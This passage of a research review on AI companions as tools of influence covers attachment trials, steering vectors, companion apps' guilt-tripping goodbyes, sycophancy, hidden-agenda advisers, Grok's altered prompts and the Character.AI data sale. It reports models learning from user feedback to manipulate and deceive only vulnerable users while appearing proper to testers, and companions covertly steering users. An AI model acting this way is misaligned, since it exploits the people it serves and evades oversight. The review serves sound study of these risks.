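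An operator trying to influence someone probably gains more from knowing about a lasting vulnerability, such as a debt, than from sensing a mood. Sensing a mood can help the operator decide when to speak, but knowing about a debt also helps it decide what to offer, and the debt will still be there next week if today's attempt fails. The debt also changes what the person has reason to do, so someone who owes three months' rent may take a bad loan in any mood. An operator who knew about both the debt and the mood could wait for the evening when the person was most frightened about the rent.

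The study of 19 models found that personal details had only a small effect, which is some evidence against this view. But it measured only opinions about policy, and being widowed, for example, may give someone no particular reason to change her mind about planning law. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model and most often rated replies as persuasive when they drew on the people's own stories, though the voice study gives reason to distrust such ratings. Vulnerabilities probably matter most for decisions about money, health and relationships, which are also the hardest to study.

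If this is right, taking away a companion's camera and microphone would reduce its potential influence only a little, and less than letting users see and delete what it remembers about them.

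## Attachment and dependence on AI companions

The argument's third premise is that attachment keeps people talking to the same system. Attachment is a lasting bond, marked by distress at separation, reliance and self-disclosure. In the largest trial so far, a warm AI made people somewhat more attached than a cold one. There is much less evidence that attachment keeps people with one particular companion, and companion apps lose many of their users.

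Attachment isn't necessarily bad, since people are attached to their friends and dogs. Dependence is more worrying. It means someone keeps wanting an activity, or wants it more and more, even though it brings less pleasure or no benefit. Addiction researchers similarly distinguish liking from wanting. For example, a gambler may still want to play a slot machine years after it stopped being fun.

### A trial that varied warmth

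To find out whether warmth causes attachment, Kirk and colleagues had to change how strongly an AI sought a relationship without changing much else about it. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and a technique called a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers took about 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one. They then searched for a list of numbers, *v*, that made warm replies more likely when they added it to the activations and cold replies more likely when they subtracted it. During the trial, they changed the activations *h* at one layer to

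*h′* = *h* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength. With two numbers instead of thousands, if *h* is (0.2, −1.0), *v* is (0.5, 0.3) and λ is 0.5, then *h′* is (0.45, −0.85).

Each participant talked to a model with one of five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaved as usual. Positive values made it joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while negative values made it formal and impersonal. Written instructions can have a similar effect, but a user can undo them by asking the AI to talk like a close friend. In simulated chats, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points.

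The trial began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,820 finished. They talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, with an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's warmth within both groups, but not whether people had one session or a month of them, so comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence.

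### Liking and wanting

In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold versions (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this lead had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, and the rest came from people getting bored with the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17.

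Attachment followed a different course. Each week, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, it was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. People also felt better understood by the warm versions (by 10.3 points), relied on them more (2.7 points) and disclosed more about themselves (2.5 points). Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, even though people felt less well understood as the weeks passed.

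Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily deepening bond. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose a paid task, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Neither possibility explains the gap between the warm and cold versions, because everyone faced the same ending and loss of pay.

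After the last session, participants could say goodbye to their AI or just finish. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra, but 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. On average, the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because participants said goodbye to the coldest version surprisingly often.

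Engagement and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth (a λ of about 0.5), and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A company that tunes its model for engagement may reach that level without considering attachment.

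People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. Despite the bond, after four weeks warmth had made no detectable difference to loneliness and social connection, or to emotional health, a combined measure of mood, anxiety and well-being. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects.

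People who discussed their emotional lives with an AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The policy group seems to have improved while the other group stayed the same, so the emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than done direct harm.

### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide a minority who become dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

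The 23% figure is weak evidence of dependence. The researchers counted any rise or fall, however small, and if both ratings had changed at random, about a quarter of participants would have been in each group. They also measured "wanting" with a single question about sadness and did not assess whether these people had trouble stopping.

The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people would have to use a warm AI instead of a cold one for one extra person to show the pattern:

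number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the warm AI − risk with the cold AI)

There was one extra case for every 23 users, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points, or about 43,000 extra cases per million users. Among people who had a warm AI and also discussed their emotional lives, there was one extra case for every 11 users, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold AI. That is a difference of about 9.1 percentage points, or about 91,000 extra cases per million.

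The published odds ratio implies that about 21% of people with a cold AI showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of those with a warm one, so most people who showed it with a warm AI would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference is larger in the combined comparison, at about 18% and 27%, and has stronger statistical support. Neither comparison is between using an AI and not using one.

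Scaling up to a million people also assumes that they would use an AI as the participants did. Kirk and colleagues paid people to come back every weekday, so the trial can't show how many would have returned by choice. The participants came from the general population, and people who seek out a companion may react differently. Steering the model towards warmth also made it much more sycophantic, so sycophancy rather than warmth may have caused some of the attachment.

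### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, and the companion can respond by trying to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companions do this. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps.

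In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Some replies hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss, and others claimed that the companion existed only for the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used no such tactic in any of its 200 replies.

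These figures don't show that the companies wanted their companions to cling to people. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, which may cling because their creators wrote them that way. But Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave like this.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

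| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 |

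The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. This overstates the effect because the comparison group, who got a friendly goodbye, hardly stayed at all. The most effective reply made people curious and kept them for an extra 82 seconds. Replies in which the companion said it needed the user had the smallest effect on time spent, messages sent and words written.

In the experiment, curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Many participants were just being polite. When the companion "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after eight that evening. The experiment probably isn't a good guide to how a plea of loneliness affects a devoted user, because guilt may matter more after months with a companion than after 15 minutes with a new one.

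These tactics may also drive people away. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people see the app as more manipulative and feel more inclined to stop using it, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. A company could therefore prolong a conversation but lose the user soon after. Influence over someone's beliefs would depend more on months of use than on an extra minute in one conversation.

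### Agreement and training on approval

A companion can also bring people back by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Participants whose AI took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

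The researchers found similar effects in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict. In one of these, giving the AI a friendly tone made no detectable difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. This fits the earlier evidence that what an AI says matters more for persuasion than how warmly it says it.

These experiments measured what people said they would do after one exchange. Despite the paper's title, that doesn't show dependence in the sense of wanting something that has stopped being enjoyable or useful. The experiments also had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results could therefore mean that the agreement attracted people or that the criticism put them off.

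Agreement is also of limited use to an operator, because it mostly pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Telling a user she is right won't change her vote. An operator might build her trust by siding with her against her sister and later use it to promote a candidate, but nobody seems to have tested whether trust carries over in this way.

A company may create a manipulative companion unintentionally. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came partly from a training signal based on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied such training by using feedback from simulated users, and found that language models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with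 everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how training on user feedback can encourage manipulation of even a small group. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, and an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users in both groups. A manipulative reply gets one from 90% of the vulnerable users but only 30% of the others. Manipulating everyone would reduce approval to about 31%, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise approval to 60.6%, so training would encourage it. A company that tracked only average approval would hardly notice the change, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would see no manipulation.

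Williams and Carroll built simulated users who rewarded manipulation, so their results show what can happen in training but not how often it happens in real products. They also tried extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

### Loneliness and well-being

Many people say that their companion helps them, and some experiments support this. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They attributed this mainly to feeling heard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that the Flourish app benefited the well-being of students in the United States in a six-week randomised trial. Flourish gives users badges and rewards for daily streaks, so an app can encourage people to return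 without making them feel bad about leaving.

In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, published in 2024, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can tell from a survey what would have happened to them without Replika, but it would be wrong to dismiss such reports. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), about 90% of the students surveyed were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students.

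Trials that last several weeks have mostly found smaller effects or none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But with so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect or a small group who became dependent.

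OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and together sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what kind of conversations they had. In the revised analysis, none of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

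In the same trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Headlines about chatbots making people lonely rest largely on this kind of finding, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use it for companionship. More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) offers a possible explanation, reporting that sustained AI companionship predicts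 lower well-being through reduced contact with people.

Current evidence suggests that talking with an AI companion often makes a lonely person feel better for a while. A month of such conversations probably has little effect on the average person's well-being, though the benefit to some people and the harm to others may be larger than the average effect.

### What attachment gives an influencer

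People's attachment to AI companions would be useful to someone trying to influence them mainly because it brings repeated contact. A companion that talks to someone every evening could renew a persuasive effect before it fades, or spread an argument over dozens of conversations so that none feels like lobbying.

Attached users also reveal a great deal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores for other signs of attachment. Those who discussed their emotional lives were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed policy in the first week and 9 points more in the fourth. In the Character.AI chats that 237 users donated to Zhang and colleagues, users sought emotional or social support in 80% of sessions. Among the conversations with the most disclosure, 61% involved emotional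 distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but an operator would learn of many lasting vulnerabilities from such conversations.

Attachment makes an AI companion hard to leave. A user who suspects that her companion is slanted would have to give up a confidant, which is harder than switching news sites. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief, and users of other systems have protested when a company withdrew a model they were fond of. Attached users might put up with behaviour that would drive a newcomer away.

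Most people don't seem to be this attached. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many users over time. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had used a warm AI for a month were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but the question was about AI in general rather than the one they had used. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations also had little effect on most measures of attachment. If a new companion can be nearly as engaging as one that remembers earlier conversations, a user who becomes suspicious of hers can replace it more easily than she could replace a friend.

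Attachment may also weaken when people learn that a companion has its own goals. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion with a goal for each conversation that was hidden from them. Some felt that it was pushing them or taking over the conversation, and one said it had "a mind of its own". When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. The goals concerned how the conversation should go, so a hidden political or commercial goal might well provoke a stronger reaction.

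Even a strong bond wouldn't prove that a companion can change what someone believes. A user may rely on a companion for comfort but ignore its political views, as many people do with a parent they love. The closest evidence of an effect on beliefs comes from the Kirk trial, where a month with a warm AI made people somewhat more inclined (by 4.9 points) to think that AI is conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect. This is a belief about AI itself, and people may have formed it from how the AI behaved, without any attempt to persuade them.

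Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion, which they planned to publish separately. Each week, participants talked with their AI about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because the researchers assigned warmth at random, the results could show whether spending weeks with a warm AI made people easier to persuade than spending weeks with a cold one.

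## Who could turn a companion to other ends

Attachment gives whoever runs a companion repeated contact with its users and much private information about them. The fourth premise is that someone could use both for an aim the users didn't choose. The means clearly exist. A developer can change every user's companion overnight, a company can sell its companions along with their users' chats, and most people in experiments don't notice when a chatbot has a hidden aim. However, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone secretly using an established companion to change its users' politics.

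The operator could be the developer, an advertiser, someone who buys the company, a state with power over the developer, or an outsider who runs a false companion from the start. These operators need different kinds of access, and some are much more likely to be caught than others.

### The developer

A companion's developer already has the access needed to turn it to other ends, because its staff write the system prompt and train the model. In early February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. People who had talked to the same companion for years found that it suddenly turned them down, and many felt its whole personality had changed. The change came days after Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. In March, after weeks of protest, Luka restored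 the feature for people who had joined before February.

A single decision by Luka affected every user at once. But the company wasn't trying to change anyone's beliefs, and the effect was obvious because users lost something they wanted. A developer that wanted to influence people secretly would have to make much subtler changes.

The best-documented political cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The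 company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

Musk has publicly complained about Grok's answers and promised to fix them. In September 2025, *The New York Times* reported that changes to Grok's instructions had moved many of its answers on political questions to the right.

If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee can sometimes redirect a chatbot without the company's approval. Both changes that xAI disowned came to light quickly because they were clumsy. Users could get Grok to reveal the first, and the second made it talk about South Africa to people who had asked about something else. A bias introduced through training would leave no such instruction to find. To detect it, someone would have to ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers.

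xAI also offers flirtatious companions in the Grok app, as Knox and colleagues note, but these cases concerned the general chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured whether they changed any user's opinions.

### Advertisers

An advertiser usually can't alter a companion, so it has to buy influence from the developer. It might pay for ads beside the replies, ads targeted using people's chats, or recommendations within the replies.

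Large companies already use conversations with AI to sell advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It also said it would not show people's chats to advertisers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see in its apps, though not in every country. Meta says it excludes conversations about subjects such as health, religion or political views.

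These promises are the companies' own and can change. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that major companies are trying out sponsored content in AI products, after earlier descriptions of advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect of putting the promotion in a chatbot's replies. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

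| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

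The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion group, only 22% of participants noticed any bias.

Letting the model argue for the sponsored books greatly increased the share of people who chose one, while showing those books first made little difference. The warning and labels together reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Keeping advertisements out of the replies, as OpenAI says it does, therefore probably protects people much more than labelling the advertisements would.

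Hiding the promotion roughly halved its effect. The openly persuasive chatbot beat random choice by about 41 points, and the one that hid the promotion beat it by about 21. An operator who wants to avoid detection may have to accept much less influence.

The stakes were very low, though. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, about two thirds took the dollar. People may be harder to steer when they care more about the choice, such as which pension to take or whom to elect president.

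### A buyer of the company

Someone who can't influence a developer might buy it. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows in unusual detail what such a buyer gets. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a firm keep operating while it deals with its debts. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets.

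These assets included an audience of 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on Character.AI, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The filing quotes the chatbot telling people who asked about privacy that it was "a safe, confidential space". The department's bankruptcy office considered the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats.

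In mid-November, Character.AI picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day, to make the opening bid of $10 million for the platform. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

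The contract the two companies signed on 16 November gave users little protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's promises about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without fresh consent and would impose no duties the buyer hadn't agreed to.

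A week later, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. Their objections appear in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors, and the data included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. The buyer could pass all of this to another owner without telling anyone. Yet Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

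The Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

At the auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that users' information will move with the platform, so they will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not move. Some children may have given a false age, so the protection depends on how reliably the company can identify them.

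The court hasn't yet approved the sale. It will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the deal around 31 December. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, the privacy expert Lucy Thompson, to advise it on what any sale would mean for users (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The judge could still restrict or block the transfer of data.

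Character.AI insists that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform. That is a reasonable answer to users who fear their chats will end up with a data broker, but it doesn't address the risk that the companions will be redirected. An owner who runs the platform has more influence than one who only holds the records. The new owner will control characters that people already confide in, and can rewrite their instructions while keeping their names, faces and memories the same.

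There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs intends to do this, and an investor may simply want a profitable business. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to keeping its safety and privacy standards, and the final terms may be stricter than those in the November contract.

A bid of $32 million comes to less than $3 per monthly user, and these users typically spend two hours a day on the platform. Many governments, political donors and wealthy individuals could afford that, though the price is low partly because of the company's troubles, and a healthy company would cost far more.

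Most sales would also attract less attention. The public learned who was behind this bid only because a bankruptcy judge insisted. A private investor's purchase of a solvent companion company would normally involve no ombudsman or auction, and users might not notice it.

### States and outsiders

A state with power over a developer can influence its companion by passing a law, threatening the company's licence or privately pressuring its managers, without owning the company or breaking into its systems. China does some of this openly. Since August 2023, its rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek commonly either refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeat the government's account.

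Companions have faced political pressure too. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce and another chatbot from its messaging service after they gave unpatriotic answers. XiaoIce had reportedly told a user that its dream was to go to America.

These cases mostly involve censoring a chatbot, which is easier than making it persuade people. Outsiders can detect censorship by asking the same question in different countries or by comparing different models' answers. A secret order would be harder to detect, especially if it affected only a few users. There seems to be no public record of a state ordering that a companion be used to win over users abroad, although states run influence campaigns with other tools.

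From the start, a false companion serves the aim of the outsider who runs it, so the outsider has nothing to redirect. The hard part is finding users and earning their trust. Romance-baiting criminals already do both with human workers, and the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues suggests that AI could take over much of that work. Platforms that host user-made characters can also supply an audience. The "therapist" and "physician" characters on Character.AI show that people will confide in a character whose credentials nobody has checked. That doesn't mean the characters' creators wanted to exploit anyone.

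Victims often discover a fraud when they lose money. A false companion that only nudged its users' opinions might never cause a loss that alerted them, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for such companions than for Grok, which millions of people can question in public.

### How often people notice a hidden aim

Most people in the book experiment didn't notice the promotion, but they had little reason to look for it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions closer to what someone might discuss with a companion. Each person faced three decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three bad ones, such as blaming oneself for the quarrel.

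Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI advisers. The first tried to help, the second had secret instructions to promote a bad option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

People switched to a bad option in 13% of the emotional decisions with the helpful adviser, and in about 42% with either of the advisers that had a hidden aim. For purchases, the figure was about 60% with a hidden aim and 28% or 36% without one (the paper gives both). Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the version of the paper published in September 2026, a hidden aim made the odds of preferring a bad option roughly five to eight times higher. This sounds more dramatic than it is, because a rise from 13% to 42% is already almost a fivefold increase in odds.

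Between 76% and 87% of participants described the advisers with hidden aims as helpful. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask whether participants suspected an ulterior motive, but some mentioned one unprompted. In the purchasing decisions, 13% did so with the second adviser and 29% with the third. In the emotional decisions, only 8% and 10% did, compared with 2.5% for the adviser that was trying to help.

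The tactics therefore seem to have made people more suspicious of the shopping adviser without making them switch to bad options more often. An operator may do better by giving a capable model a simple aim than by teaching it such tactics. But the participants' choices had no real consequences, so the figures could be too high for important decisions. They could also be too low for distressed users, because the researchers excluded people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable.

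Experts might resist better, at least within their own field. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals who use data to work out cause and effect. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, a summary Anthropic published in October 2026, the researchers say they wanted to check the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the rest of the work.

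Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deciding whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme. This involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to argue honestly, leave the data alone and switch if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

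The experts went along with the agent 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

This is an imperfect measure of noticing, because someone can know where an idea came from and not mention it. Following the agent also wasn't foolish, since neither option was wrong, and experts might well have refused a bad one. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no statistically clear effect, but its leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The prediction analysis was exploratory, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants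 had started.

The study is still worrying because the agent was honest, so a fact-checker might check such a conversation and find nothing false. The influence shows up only when someone compares many conversations and sees that people's conclusions vary with the coin flip.

Steering may be hard to keep secret on a large platform, even if only a small share of users notice it. If an operator steered a million people and 10% became suspicious, 100,000 people would suspect it. Their suspicions might also be accurate. In the book experiment, when people noticed bias from the chatbot that hid its persuasion, 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

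But each of them would have seen only their own private conversations, so they would need to compare notes or persuade a journalist to investigate. An operator could also reduce the risk of detection by steering fewer people, much as the models trained by Williams and Carroll learned to manipulate only vulnerable users, but the influence would then be less of a mass phenomenon.

### Would a company risk its users' trust?

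Many people doubt that a company would do any of this, because a companion is worthless if its users don't trust it. Some evidence supports this view. Luka partly reversed its decision after users protested, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. De Freitas and colleagues found that clingy goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using an app.

This gives more protection when the company has more to lose. Suppose that secretly promoting a client's cause would earn $5 million and has a 10% chance of coming to light. A company with $1 billion of future business at risk would lose $100 million on average, far more than it would earn. A company with only $30 million at risk would lose $3 million on average and come out ahead. Firms in financial trouble have the least to lose, and when Character.AI went bankrupt, its users found out how little they could rely on what the company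 and its chatbot had told them about privacy.

Users may also react less strongly than the objection assumes. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose again between their book and the dollar. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. On net, about one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The rest stood by their choice after learning that someone had tried to influence it. This measures how they felt about the book, though, and they might still have refused to use the chatbot again.

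The objection also depends on the operator wanting to keep its customers. A new owner with a political aim might accept losing half the users if the other half were still listening to the companion in the month before an election. A state can force a company to comply even if that drives customers away, and a fraudster doesn't plan to keep anyone's trust for long.

The fear of losing trust is probably a good safeguard against blatant manipulation by a large, profitable developer. It is a weaker safeguard against a slight bias on a single issue, which few people would notice and the company could blame on an employee or a training mistake.

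## How influence could spread from individuals to groups

A redirected companion would change people one private conversation at a time. The argument's fifth premise is that these effects also reach groups and whole populations, but there is much less evidence about groups than about individuals. In small experiments, several AI agents that agree with each other can influence a person more than one agent does. Influence operations already use AI to run false personas, but most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people. There seems to be no documented case of an outside operator using AI to take lasting control of a community.

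### Fake accounts, false agreement and capture

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. Synthetic consensus is the false impression, created by fake participants, that many independent people agree. Group capture goes further because it requires lasting control by an outside operator.

Suppose a company that sells a supplement creates ten fake patients in an online forum for people with migraine. This is coordinated inauthentic behaviour from the first post, even if everybody ignores the fake patients. If real members come to believe that most people there take the supplement, the company has created a synthetic consensus. It has captured the forum only if it can keep deciding what the forum recommends, perhaps because members have elected its fake patients as moderators.

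AI could influence a group in at least three ways. One provider could nudge many users of its companion in the same direction. An operator could put many false personas into one community. Or people attached to an AI could find each other and organise around it, with or without anyone's encouragement. Only the false personas involve fake accounts, so someone looking for coordinated inauthentic behaviour would miss the other two.

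### One provider, many users

If a residents' association of 100 people is about to reject a cycle lane by 52 votes to 48, a companion that some of them use could reverse the result to 51 to 49 in favour by persuading three opponents. The three would argue for the lane sincerely, so their neighbours would have no reason to suspect the companion's influence. Group capture would require more than winning one vote, because the provider would have to keep getting its way after members had argued back, switched companions or lost interest.

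People may also carry a chatbot's influence into their conversations with each other. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking with a chatbot, then discussed the same topic with another person. Chatbots that expressed opinions changed people's stances and how they communicated in the later discussion. An effect on one follow-up conversation does not establish that chatbots can change a group's norms.

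A group can even drift towards an AI's way of seeing things without anyone intending it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the researchers paired players at random, then showed them their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. Nobody gave the agents a description to promote.

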